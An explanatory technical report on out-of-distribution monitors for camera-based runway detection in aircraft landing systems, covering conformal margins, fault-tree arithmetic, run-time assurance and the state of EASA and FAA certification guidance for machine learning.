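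A system that cuts off part of the runway in a quarter of its crops would still need a lower $\alpha$. For 99% containment, the method needs at least 399 calibration examples, because the error rate allowed on each side is only 0.25%. If images of the same runway are too alike to count separately, those examples must come from at least 399 runways. The margins would also grow, and the larger crops would give the corner network fewer pixels of the runway.

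The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, so it does not cover fog if the calibration images were all taken in clear weather. It also covers only boxes that match a real runway. If the detector misses a runway, there is no box to enlarge, and if it mistakes a river for a runway, the river gets a larger box. The margins make an ordinary error less harmful, but they don't identify the images on which the detector has failed.

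### Are the runway features present?

The Stanford landing network of 2026 has a check on its internal features, which reached an AUROC of 0.96 using 34 of 512 learned atoms. Valentin and colleagues call an image out-of-model-scope if it contains too few of the features the network relies on. Guérin and colleagues had earlier used the term for an image on which the network's output is wrong. If an image contains every expected feature but the network places a corner ten pixels from its true position, the image is out-of-model-scope by the earlier definition, but the Stanford check would accept it.

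The check computes the probability that an image is acceptable as

$$\hat p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \le 0,\quad \beta_j \ge 0,$$

where $a_j$ is 1 if atom $j$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Because $b$ can't be positive, an image with none of the selected atoms gets a probability of at most one half. Because the weights can't be negative, each active atom can only make acceptance more likely. A blank image therefore fails, as it should. But an unfamiliar object can't lower the probability by adding atoms of its own, and a road that activates the atoms for runway edges may pass.

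The figure of 0.96 comes from an artificial test in which the acceptable images are crops that contain the runway, and the unacceptable ones are crops of the same pictures that leave out all four runway corners. The test shows that the check can detect a missing runway, but not that it can detect wrong corners on a runway that is in view, such as the occluded runways that raised this network's average error. The team also learned the atoms from the same collection of test images that supplied the crops, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

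Of the three output checks, only the conformal margins formally require exchangeability. The feature check has no formal guarantee, but its weights and measured performance come from LARD crops, so they are evidence only for similar images. The geometric check depends less on familiar data than the others. Its false alarm rate may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions because the network learned its uncertainties from training images. But the runway's dimensions stay the same in any weather, so corners that are far from any possible view are still good evidence of an error.

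### An error that every check accepts

About 64% of the images that Valentin and colleagues used in 2026 come from airports with parallel runways. The team had to paint a small coloured square in the corner of those images to show the network which runway to locate. A network that ignored this cue could locate the neighbouring runway instead, which has the same length and width.

The aircraft is inside the landing cone, and the image is as familiar as any other. The four corners fit a runway with the right dimensions, so the geometric misfit is small. The enlarged box contains a whole runway with all the expected features. But it is the wrong runway, so the computed position is off by the distance between the two runways, which can be several hundred metres.

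No check on the image or its features can be expected to reveal this error, because the picture is ordinary and the network's only mistake is choosing the wrong runway. Comparing the camera-based position with a second source could reveal it. Dario and colleagues already assume, for their design-domain monitor, that the aircraft has satellite navigation, and the satellite position would differ from the camera-based one by several hundred metres.

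## What an alarm does for the safety of the aircraft

An out-of-distribution alarm makes a landing safer only if the rest of the aircraft responds to it well. The right response depends on how long the alarm lasts and what else can guide the aircraft at that moment. Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to plan the response before deployment, including what the system does immediately and how people then assess and fix the cause.

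### From one rejected image to a missed approach

The 2021 FAA–Daedalean landing system is designed to ignore the networks' output for any image that the monitor flags. Losing one image matters little because the next arrives a sixth of a second later. Until then, the filter predicts the aircraft's position from earlier estimates and a model of how an aircraft descends, a process called *coasting*. If the system still can't locate the runway after a short period, it stops giving guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues also specify a function that uses the last known position to decide whether the aircraft should abort the landing.

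Coasting gets less accurate with time. This filter uses only images, not inertial measurements or the pilot's control inputs, so it can't detect a turn while coasting. If a light aircraft is flying at 35 metres per second and its direction changes by 2 degrees just as the images become unusable, the predicted position will be about 4 metres too far to one side after 3 seconds and 12 metres after 10. On a runway 30 metres wide, 12 metres is most of the way from the centreline to the edge. Balduzzi and colleagues list an extrapolated position among the possible causes of wrong guidance, so coasting for too long can cause a worse failure than the one it was meant to handle.

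The filter may also start coasting from a bad estimate. If the monitor takes four seconds to detect a change, 24 images have already influenced the filter, and any error they caused stays in the estimate. The system could return to an estimate from before the change, but that depends on identifying when the change began. A cumulative sum gives a rough start time, because the change probably began soon after the sum was last at zero.

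If the vision system only advises a pilot, the pilot continues by eye once guidance stops. This should be possible because the operating limits require daylight and good visibility. If the aircraft lands itself, a higher-level system has to switch to another landing method or fly a missed approach, climbing away from the runway.

### Lost guidance and wrong guidance

Aviation rates failure conditions, in order of severity, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Balduzzi and colleagues rated the failures of their system for both uses:

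| Failure condition | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance lost, with an indication | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, without an indication | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance wrong, with an indication | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance wrong, without an indication | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring gives spurious alerts | Minor | Minor |

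If the guidance is wrong, an alarm reduces a major or catastrophic failure to a minor one. A false alarm causes a minor failure where there would have been none. Losing the monitor is as severe as the wrong guidance it should detect, because nothing else in the system would detect the error.

The minor ratings are based on the assumption that there is another way to land, which no longer holds after touchdown. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a July 2026 report for the FAA by Paul, Prince and colleagues, analyses a hypothetical system that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along the runway centreline while it slows down. It rates loss of steering as catastrophic, the same as incorrect steering. The system has an input filter that keeps out-of-distribution images from the network. The report lists the blocking of such an image as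 a failure condition because the network then produces no output. For this system, even a correct alarm can contribute to a catastrophe unless something else can steer.

### A small fault tree

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The engineer multiplies the probabilities of independent causes that must occur together, and adds the probabilities of rare causes when any one of them is enough. Balduzzi and colleagues drew such a tree for unnoticed wrong guidance, which requires both wrong guidance and the loss of the function that would indicate it. The guidance might be wrong because the system has locked onto an object that is not a runway, or because the crew selected the wrong runway. An out-of-distribution monitor can help with the first of these causes but not the second.

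Their tree contains no probabilities, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose an aircraft meets out-of-distribution conditions in one of 1,000 approaches, the network's output is wrong in half of these, and the monitor misses 5% of the wrong ones. The probability of unnoticed wrong guidance from this source is

$$\frac{1}{1000}\times\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{20} = 2.5\times 10^{-5},$$

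or 2.5 of 100,000 approaches. Without the monitor it would be 50 of 100,000, so the monitor reduces the risk by a factor of 20.

The 5% miss rate has to apply to approaches with a wrong output. A test of the monitor alone gives the miss rate among all out-of-distribution approaches, which may be different. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 approaches are out of distribution, and that 50 of those have a wrong output. A monitor with an overall miss rate of 5% misses five of the 100. If all five have a wrong output, wrong guidance goes unnoticed five times instead of 2.5, and the monitor reduces such cases by a factor of 10 instead of 20.

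Errors on familiar images add a second branch to the tree. If the output is wrong in one of every 10,000 familiar approaches, this branch adds 10 errors per 100,000 approaches. The monitor will stop few of them because the images look ordinary. The total is then about 12.5 per 100,000, and a perfect out-of-distribution monitor would reduce it only to 10.

For an autonomous airliner, the target for catastrophic failure conditions is $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. With one approach per hour, the aircraft's other barriers could miss only one in 125,000 of the remaining wrong outputs. On paper, a comparison with the satellite position that misses one wrong output in 1,000 and an independent height check that misses one in 125 would be enough. The monitor's factor of 20 is useful, but the other barriers have to provide most of the risk reduction.

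The factor also comes at a price. Suppose the monitor computes one score per approach, which follows a bell curve on familiar approaches and the same curve, shifted up by three standard deviations, on out-of-distribution ones. Suppose also that the score is unrelated to whether the output is wrong. A stricter threshold, meaning one that flags more approaches, has this effect per 100,000 approaches:

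| Miss rate | Unnoticed wrong guidance in out-of-distribution conditions | Familiar approaches that lose guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 8,800 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 25,000 |

Lowering the miss rate from 5% to 1% prevents two cases of unnoticed wrong guidance but withdraws guidance from about 16,000 additional familiar approaches. This reduces the overall risk only if a case of unnoticed wrong guidance is at least 8,000 times as likely to end in an accident as a needless withdrawal. The ratio may be that high for advice to a pilot in daylight, who can easily do without it. It is certainly lower for steering after touchdown if both failures are equally dangerous and there is no backup. Then even the setting with a 25% miss rate does more harm than good, since it prevents 37.5 cases of wrong guidance while causing 1,000 needless losses of guidance.

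### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying probabilities is only correct if the barriers fail independently. A network and its monitor may instead fail for the same reason. Let $\beta$ be the share of wrong outputs whose cause also prevents the monitor from raising an alarm, and let $m$ be the monitor's miss rate for the rest. The overall miss rate is then

$$\beta + (1-\beta)\,m.$$

With $m = 5\%$ and $\beta = 20\%$, the monitor misses 24% of wrong outputs. In the example above, this leaves 12 cases of unnoticed wrong guidance per 100,000 approaches, so the monitor reduces such cases by a factor of about 4 instead of 20.

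A second monitor with the same weakness hardly helps. If each monitor independently misses 5% of the cases that the shared cause doesn't affect, the overall miss rate is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.05^2 = 20.2\%$, which still leaves about 10 missed cases. Ignoring the shared cause and multiplying the two 5% miss rates would give 0.125 missed cases, too low by a factor of 80. However many monitors the aircraft carries, the miss rate can't fall below $\beta$ unless one of them is immune to the shared cause.

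Shared training data is one such cause. Daedalean's annotators labelled more than 200,000 real images by hand, and Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a network may learn a systematic labelling error that testing does not reveal, because the test labels contain it too. If annotators consistently placed the near end of a certain kind of runway too far forward, the network would do the same, and an out-of-distribution monitor would not flag the images, because they resemble the training data. Shared features are another cause. For example, the network and a monitor based on its features might both mistake the river for a runway. A shared camera is a third, because if it freezes on a good picture, every component that depends on it receives a plausible image.

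Extra cameras protect against one camera freezing, but not against darkness, which affects them all. The hypothetical runway-steering system has cameras on the nose and both wings, each with its own input filter and network. If all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles, the flight management system must announce a failure. This rule may catch errors that differ between the three channels. But the network that Paul and colleagues use is much less accurate at night. Its loss, which adds the squared errors in position and heading, is 15.7 on night images and between 2.7 and 3.7 in the other three lighting conditions. If all three channels use this network, they will get worse as night falls. If their errors are also similar, the results won't disagree enough to trigger the announcement.

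A satellite receiver is a much better second barrier because it does not depend on the camera or the training data, but it can fail together with part of the monitoring. The 2021 landing system uses a rough position from satellite and inertial navigation to check that the aircraft is within its operating limits. Jamming could disable or weaken this check and any comparison between the satellite and camera positions. Jamming is also one of the situations in which a pilot would most want camera guidance.

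The residual hazard that Dario and colleagues measured in their runway experiments includes the effect of any shared cause affecting the test images. It can't include labelling errors, because the labels define which outputs are wrong.

### A trusted monitor with a simple fallback

One way to use a network that engineers can't fully verify is to surround it with components that they can. The current edition of ASTM International's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), calls this *run-time assurance*. It presents the approach as an alternative to design-time assurance, which means evidence that engineers gather before the aircraft flies. Under the standard, the network, or any other complex function, controls the aircraft while a safety monitor checks for unsafe conditions. If the monitor detects one, a switch gives control to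 a simpler recovery function. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all meet established aviation standards, but the complex function need not.

An appendix to the 2017 edition treats a human pilot as the complex function. The monitor and the recovery function keep the aircraft from flying into the ground, whatever the pilot's reasons for descending. This works because a computer can predict a collision with the terrain without a model of the pilot. The examples in ASTM (2021) include ground collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot.

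In 2020, Cofer and colleagues demonstrated the architecture on an aircraft that taxies along a runway. As Cima and colleagues describe it, a neural network finds the centreline in camera images, and the monitor can stop the aircraft for any of three reasons:

- satellite and inertial navigation show that the aircraft has strayed too far outside its safety margins;
- a conventional image-processing program disagrees strongly with the network about where the centreline is;
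- an autoencoder, as described earlier, finds the image unfamiliar.

The autoencoder can stop the aircraft, but it is the untrusted component mentioned earlier. The position check works without it, so if the autoencoder accepts an unfamiliar image and the network steers the wrong way, the aircraft still stops once it has strayed too far.

The position limit must leave room to stop. For example, an aircraft that taxies at 5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 12.5 metres to stop. If it is heading 10 degrees away from the centreline, it moves another 2.2 metres sideways in that distance. The limit must therefore be at least 2.2 metres inside the edge of the safe area, with a further allowance for navigation errors and reaction time. An early alarm from the autoencoder might stop the aircraft before it reaches the limit, which is helpful even if the safety argument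 does not depend on it.

### Whether the fallback and the monitor can be simple

Cima and colleagues accept that this architecture can be valid where it is possible, but doubt that it is possible in general. They add that EASA does not accept the 2017 edition of F3269 as a way to show compliance.

Their first objection is that a safe fallback may not exist. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but standing still on an active runway may be dangerous, and needless stops disrupt other airlines and air traffic control. An aircraft on approach can't stop, but it can fly a missed approach. This is routine for a pilot with a clear view, but an aircraft without a pilot needs a trusted source of navigation other than the camera system that has just failed. For the system that steers after touchdown, Paul and colleagues provide three channels instead of a fallback, so that one can fail while the others continue.

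The second objection is that recognising danger may be as hard as the original task. To notice another aircraft on the runway, for example, a monitor needs its own learned vision, and proving that the monitor works is at least as hard as proving that the network does. Cima and colleagues argue that if a monitor needs that much complexity, engineers can probably build a more reliable system by putting the complexity into the main function.

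Work from 2025 partly supports the case for run-time assurance, because some useful monitors are far simpler than the network they check. For example, the geometric check by Valentin and colleagues can reveal a misplaced runway end without recognising anything in the image, though it can't distinguish two runways of the same size. Out-of-distribution detectors support the case less well, because many are themselves learned, and Cima and colleagues hold that they need the same kind of statistical analysis as the network.

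### A safe system that rarely works

Even a perfect monitor would not make the network more reliable. If the network fails in 40% of approaches and the monitor always notices, nobody follows wrong guidance, but the pilot has no guidance in those approaches. Supporters of monitoring largely concede this, since their claim is about safety. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), which describes the approach behind the taxiing demonstration, says that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the architecture to keep this from affecting safety. That is good enough when the network gives a pilot optional advice, but not when it steers the aircraft after touchdown, because the aircraft then needs the function to work in order to be safe.

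Cima and colleagues also warn that the switch can introduce new dangers, because the combined system may behave in ways that none of its parts would. They blame failures of this kind of architecture for the nuclear disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In a landing system, if the score hovers around the threshold, control might pass back and forth between two sources of guidance that disagree by several metres. Requiring a long run of accepted images before the network regains control would prevent this, but the aircraft would go without the network's guidance for longer.

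Another remedy is to avoid an abrupt switch. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) applies assurance arguments to a neural network controller with an active set invariance filter. Such a filter changes the controller's commands only as much as necessary to keep the aircraft within a set of safe states. It requires an estimate of the aircraft's state, so it can't protect against a wrong position if the camera is the only source of position data.

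Rowanhill and colleagues also give a reason to want this architecture despite the objections. They consider neural network controllers difficult or impossible to certify under the US military's airworthiness criteria, partly because of their complexity. If that is right, the advice to put more complexity into the main function leads to a system that may be impossible to certify. The architecture also has support among people in industry and government. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include employees of Boeing, the FAA and DLR, explain the thinking behind the standard's revision in *ASTM F3269*, though an FAA employee's co-authorship does not imply the agency's approval.

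The two sides disagree mainly about whether a monitor can lower the standard of evidence required for the network. Cima and colleagues say it can't. They want the network, its tracking software and the out-of-distribution monitor to meet a high standard together, though they leave open whether future work could justify some credit for run-time assurance. The 2026 study by Paul and colleagues is closer to their position. It requires evidence about the network's training and testing before flight, and adds the input filters and the comparison between channels as further protection. It does not answer the basic question of how to define an abnormal input for those filters when the inputs are as complex as camera images.

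## What a certification case can claim

A manufacturer seeking approval for a learned landing system submits a certification case, a set of claims about the system with evidence for each. The aviation authority decides which claims it needs and whether the evidence is good enough. As of late 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA has complete rules for machine learning, so applicants have to settle much of this with the authority project by project.

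The amount of evidence a component needs depends on its *design assurance level* (DAL), which is set by the worst failure it could cause. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous ones, C for major ones and D for minor ones. Under the hazard ratings of the FAA–Daedalean project, a landing system that only advises the pilot would be level C, and one that lands the aircraft by itself would be level A. The monitor would have the same level as the guidance it checks, because losing the monitor is as severe as unnoticed wrong guidance.

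### European guidance and proposed rules

EASA published its first concept paper on machine learning in December 2021. A concept paper is not binding by itself, but EASA can make it binding for a project through a special condition, which is a requirement for a novel feature that the existing rules do not cover. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), an EASA special condition, requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in the concept paper's main chapter. The special condition refers to the specifications for small aeroplanes.

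EASA published Issue 02 of the concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in 2024. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with one as a team. EASA says the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", but that the agency may refer to it in a project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which EASA and the applicant settle an open question. The 2022 special condition cites the first issue, so an applicant has to agree with EASA on which issue applies.

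Much of the guidance concerns learning assurance, the planned activities that show a learned component meets its requirements. EASA lists the "completeness/representativeness of data sets" among the main challenges. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) summarises the objectives from the viewpoint of three manufacturers, Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. Under objectives DM-07 and DM-08, the applicant defines how complete, accurate and correctly labelled the data must be, then verifies the data against that definition. LM-02 and LM-05 call for performance tests on independent data that reflect the operating conditions. LM-04 calls for a quantified bound on generalisation, such as a limit on how far the true average error can exceed the measured one.

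An out-of-distribution monitor can't replace development data that cover the design domain. Suppose the domain includes snow-covered airfields but the development data contain none. A good monitor would flag approaches to these airfields, which is better than using guidance that nobody has tested there. But the data objectives require the applicant to fill this gap in the data before the aircraft enters service. If a monitor raises many more alarms inside the design domain than its calibration predicts, that is evidence that the applicant's data don't represent the domain.

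Connecting the data to the design domain is hard. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes EASA's guidance on this step as limited. Developers start with assumptions about how the whole system will operate, such as "daylight approaches in good visibility". From these they must derive the design domain of the learned component and of each network in it, and record how they derived each one. For the 2021 landing system, this would mean writing separate limits for the detector, which receives whole images, and for the second network, which receives only crops.

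Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that EASA expects additional safety measures where applicants can't fully explain a model's internal logic. A runtime monitor is an obvious candidate, but the paper lists monitors among the methods still being explored as acceptable means of compliance, along with formal analysis of networks and automated generation of test data.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept no learned components at level A or B, and will accept others only if they are trained before flight by supervised learning, which uses labelled examples. The version of the landing system that advises a pilot could therefore qualify at level C, but neither the autonomous version nor a learned monitor for it could. The restriction to supervised learning could also exclude several monitors from earlier sections, even at level C, because autoencoders, normalising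 flows and DINOv2 are trained on images without labels. The DLR monitor might avoid this problem because it needs little more than fitted limits on four measured image properties.

EASA is developing formal rules on AI trustworthiness. It published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. An acceptable means of compliance is a way of satisfying a rule that the authority has agreed to in advance, though an applicant may propose another. On its consultation page, EASA presents the proposal as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. EASA's terms of reference base this rulemaking on Issue 02 of the concept paper, so the paper is a reasonable guide to what may become binding.

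The comment period for NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026, but EASA had not yet responded to the comments by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The NPA was therefore still a proposal without legal force, and it covers only systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to each area of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, gave 2026 as the planned date for this proposal, but it had not been published when AVweb wrote. For landings without a pilot, the nearest text is a draft of the concept paper's third issue, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations with no human present. EASA (2026) opened this draft for comment until 12 August.

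### The joint industry standard

EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and SAE International are writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for the development and certification of aeronautical products that contain learned components. Their joint committee dates from 2019. A draft was open for comment until mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In its slides for an FAA meeting that August, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the committee gave June 2026 as the target for publication.

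EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, published in June 2026, still lists ED-324 as under development. Work will continue after the main text appears, since EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives the end of June 2027 as the target for a companion report with supporting information. Publication alone would not make the standard binding. An industry standard becomes useful to an applicant once an authority recognises it as a means of compliance. EASA intends to draw on WG-114's work when it completes its own means of compliance, so the standard could eventually matter a great deal for monitors.

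### The FAA's project-by-project approach

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA as writing general guidance before approving products, while the FAA learns from individual products before writing general guidance. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance recommends starting with low-criticality functions and with networks that no longer learn in service, and using new methods only where existing ones are clearly inadequate. The roadmap is a non-binding strategy. Applicants must still satisfy the airworthiness regulations, and the FAA uses a document called an issue paper to agree with an applicant on how a novel design can do so.

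Collins Aerospace has completed this process for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company chose this function partly because a failure would have only minor consequences, which put it at level D. Collins described the network, its design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on which evidence would show compliance and recorded this in an approved issue paper. The network replaces a more demanding algorithm, which presumably also gave the engineers correct answers to test against. Nobody has an equivalent algorithm for runway images, so the landing case is harder.

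The FAA and NASA are considering a more general approach, the *Overarching Properties*, as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't suit. An applicant has to show that a product has three properties. *Intent* means the written requirements express what people need from the product. *Correctness* means the product meets those requirements under foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means anything the product does beyond the requirements has no unacceptable effect.

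If the aircraft needs protection from fog, the requirement "flag at most 1% of familiar images" would fail on intent, because a monitor can meet it and still miss every foggy image. Correctness would include showing that the monitor produces the same scores on the aircraft's computer as on the development computer. If the monitor has learned to flag every airfield near water, although no requirement mentions water, innocuity would require the applicant to show that losing guidance at those airfields is acceptable.

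Paul and colleagues earlier used the three properties to build a safety argument for a level D function. Their 2026 study extends this approach to the hypothetical level A runway-steering system, because the earlier example had a simple operating environment and its failure would have had only minor consequences. The argument has to connect evidence about a network's data, accuracy and robustness to the hazards of the whole aircraft. For an input filter, a good AUROC would be a small part of such an argument. The FAA sponsored the study, but according to a notice at the front, it is not FAA policy, so an applicant can use its reasoning but can't cite it as an agreed means of compliance.

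### Systems awaiting approval

PilotEye, from Daedalean and the avionics company Avidyne, is the camera system closest to certification. It detects aircraft that don't announce their position electronically, such as gliders and drones. According to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, a company account, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which permits a modification to an existing aircraft design. EASA is validating the work at the same time. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) gives the intended assurance level as C for both PilotEye and a helicopter version called Ailumina Vista.

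In October 2025, AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected EASA to certify runway-overrun warning systems first, then traffic-detection systems. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reported that EASA's AI programme manager had suggested a traffic-detection system could be approved in early 2026. It is unclear whether either type of system has since been certified.

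None of these accounts mentions an out-of-distribution monitor, and no approved or pending civil aircraft system appears to be known to rely on one in its safety case. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper includes a Daedalean landing system among its worked examples, but these illustrate the objectives and are not approvals. An applicant who wants to rely on such a monitor therefore has no public precedent.

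### Seven candidate claims

Without a precedent, an applicant has to decide which claims the statistics can support. The table covers seven that an applicant might want to make. "Supportable" means the test can support the claim if the stated assumption holds.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Assumption | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises a false alarm on at most 1% of familiar approaches | At least 99 held-out familiar approaches, to different runways if approaches to one runway are alike | Approaches in service are exchangeable with the held-out ones | Supportable |
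| The monitor flags at least 95% of approaches in a named kind of fog | An independent sample of such approaches, tested with a fixed threshold | Fog in service is like the sampled fog | Supportable |
| The monitor detects departures from the listed, measurable limits of the design domain | The accuracy of each sensor, and tests on both sides of each limit | The sensors work as specified | Supportable |
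| The monitor detects every out-of-distribution input | Tests against every possible source | The score separates every source from the familiar one, which no practical score does | Not supportable |
| An unflagged image is in-distribution | The share of unfamiliar images in service, and the power against each source | The list of sources is complete and their shares stay the same | Not supportable by the test alone |
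| An unflagged output is correct | The network's error rate on accepted images, including familiar ones | The labelled test images represent those in service | Not supportable by the test alone |
| Undetected failures are rarer than a stated number per flight hour | How often each condition occurs, how often the network fails in it, and how often the monitor misses those failures | The list of conditions is complete, and the analysis includes shared causes of failure | Not supportable by the test alone |

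Even with the additional evidence, the applicant could give only a probability that an unflagged image is in-distribution or that an unflagged output is correct. If the case requires certainty about a particular image, the applicant would need a different kind of check.

The claim about listed limits is the most straightforward, but it depends on how accurate the measurements are. A computer can calculate the sun's height almost exactly from the time and position, but the distance from the runway is less certain. The 2021 landing system sets a maximum of 2 nautical miles. If the position error has a standard deviation of 20 metres, a monitor that applies this limit as written misses about half the cases in which the aircraft is just outside it. Moving the monitor's limit 47 metres closer to the runway raises the detection rate for these cases to 99%, and the change is negligible on an approach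 several kilometres long.

Visibility is more difficult because a weather report may be half an hour old and describe conditions at the airport instead of along the approach path. The system requires at least 4 kilometres, but the applicant can claim only that the monitor detects *reported* visibility below that. A bank of fog between the aircraft and the weather station would not count as a missed detection under this wording, although it might well mislead the network.

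An applicant can also make an image property part of the design domain, for example by including a range for mean image brightness in the written limits. The monitor can check this limit exactly, so nobody has to estimate its power to detect images outside the range. The applicant must instead show, with an ordinary performance test, that the network works throughout the range. But a brightness range is a poor substitute for a limit on fog, because a foggy image can have the same mean brightness as a clear one.

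### A failure rate per flight hour

The most valuable claim for a certification case would be an upper limit on the rate of undetected failures per flight hour. One way to support it is to accumulate enough flight hours without an undetected failure. Showing a rate below $10^{-5}$ per hour with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 such hours, by the same statistics that limit the miss rate after a test without misses. A fleet of 100 small aircraft that each fly 300 hours a year would need ten years to show this, and 100,000 years to show a rate below $10^{-9}$.

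The alternative is to multiply separately estimated probabilities in a fault tree. Suppose tests and weather records show, each with 95% confidence, that an aircraft meets a certain type of fog on at most one approach in 1,000, that the network is wrong on at most half of those approaches, and that the monitor misses at most 10% of the wrong outputs. Then, with at least 85% confidence, all three bounds hold, and the monitor misses wrong guidance in this fog on at most 5 in 100,000 approaches.

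This figure covers only one kind of fog. The applicant needs similar figures for every other named condition, for errors on familiar images, and for conditions that nobody has named. The last is the hardest to obtain. To show that unnamed conditions together affect fewer than one approach in 100,000, the applicant would need about 300,000 approaches in which none occurred. Someone would also have to review the recordings and recognise any unnamed condition in them. The monitor's alarms aren't enough for this, because the applicant is trying to bound how often the monitor misses such conditions.

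### One claim in full

A claim about a named condition is narrower, but an applicant can test it with a manageable number of flights. It also has to include the false alarm rate at the same threshold, since a monitor that always raises an alarm detects everything. An applicant might write the following, in which all the numbers are invented:

> This claim covers version 2.1 of the monitor, with its threshold at 7.4, used with the specified camera and aircraft type on daylight approaches to 600 listed airports. None of these airports supplied images for developing the network, designing the score or setting the threshold. When fog reduces the measured visibility at the airport to between 1 and 2 kilometres, the monitor raises an alarm before the aircraft is within 1 nautical mile of the runway on at least 95% of approaches. Within the design domain, it raises a false alarm on at most 5% of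 approaches. Each rate is averaged with equal weight for every listed airport where the condition occurs. Each bound has 95% confidence, and the two hold together with at least 90% confidence. For the fog test, the applicant drew 93 airports at random from the listed airports that have such fog, and flew one approach to each, on different days throughout the year. The pilot landed by other instruments while the monitor ran in the background, and the monitor missed one approach. For the false alarm test, the applicant drew 208 listed airports at random and flew one approach to each within the design domain. The monitor raised a false alarm on five. The applicant chose both sample sizes in advance and did not change the monitor during or after the tests. The claim does not cover thinner or denser fog, other causes of poor visibility, night, or whether the guidance is correct when the monitor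 raises no alarm. The applicant will withdraw the claim if the monitor misses four or more of the first 20 fog approaches in service, or raises a false alarm on more than ten of the first 100 approaches within the design domain, counting one approach per airport. The claim also lapses after any change to the camera, the image processing or the list of airports, until the applicant has repeated the tests.

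The sample sizes follow from the binomial distribution. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of at most one miss in 93 approaches would be just under 5%. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, the chance of at most five false alarms in 208 approaches would also be just under 5%. With two misses in the fog test, the upper bound on the miss rate would have been 6.6%, and the applicant could not have claimed 95% detection. Drawing the airports at random means the applicant does not have to argue that a conveniently chosen set resembles the rest.

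The false alarm bound is calculated from new landing approaches that were not in the calibration set used to choose the threshold. It therefore applies to the particular threshold on the aircraft, whereas the conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets. Collecting these approaches requires another 208 test flights.

The conditions for withdrawal are a compromise between the risk of withdrawing a sound claim and the risk of keeping one that no longer holds. If the monitor misses 5% of fog approaches, the chance of four or more misses in 20 is 1.6%. If the miss rate has risen to 30%, the chance is 89%. A smaller rise, to 10% for example, would probably go unnoticed with only 20 approaches. More data are available within the design domain, where the chance of more than ten false alarms in 100 approaches is 1.1% if the false alarm rate is 5%, and 90% if it has risen to 15%.

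Someone has to collect data from approaches flown in such fog. The aircraft should rarely meet this fog with the guidance switched on, because the fog is outside the design domain, so the monitor should keep recording when the guidance is off. Analysts can then compare the monitor's alarms with the airport's visibility measurements. This fits the European guidance, which, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, uses data recordings to monitor safe use and support continuous safety assessment.

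### Whether a learned monitor can earn safety credit

A monitor receives *safety credit* if an authority accepts less evidence or lower performance from the rest of the system because the monitor is there. For example, it might accept a lower assurance level for the network, or a lower probability of unnoticed wrong guidance in the fault tree. If a monitor receives no credit, the network, the checks on the design domain and the other barriers must be sufficient without it.

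The more ambitious goal is to lower the network's assurance level. Conventional practice sometimes allows lower levels for two independent components if a serious failure would occur only when both fail. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow this merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. This position agrees with the EASA–Daedalean report's objections to monitor-based architectures but conflicts with the run-time assurance that ASTM's standard describes.

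The two sides disagree less about *learned* monitors, however. Run-time assurance requires a trusted monitor, and a learned one is hard to verify for the same reasons as the network it monitors. Even the 2020 taxiing demonstration did not rely on its autoencoder for safety. Run-time assurance, the main architecture that supporters of monitoring propose, therefore offers little support for using a learned monitor to lower the network's assurance level.

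The argument for giving a monitor credit in a fault tree is stronger. If the monitor has caught 92 of 93 randomly sampled fog approaches, assuming it would detect none ignores good evidence. Aviation already relies on imperfect statistical checks, such as the consistency test in satellite navigation receivers. A cautious authority could accept a measured detection rate for one named condition and assume no detection in any other.

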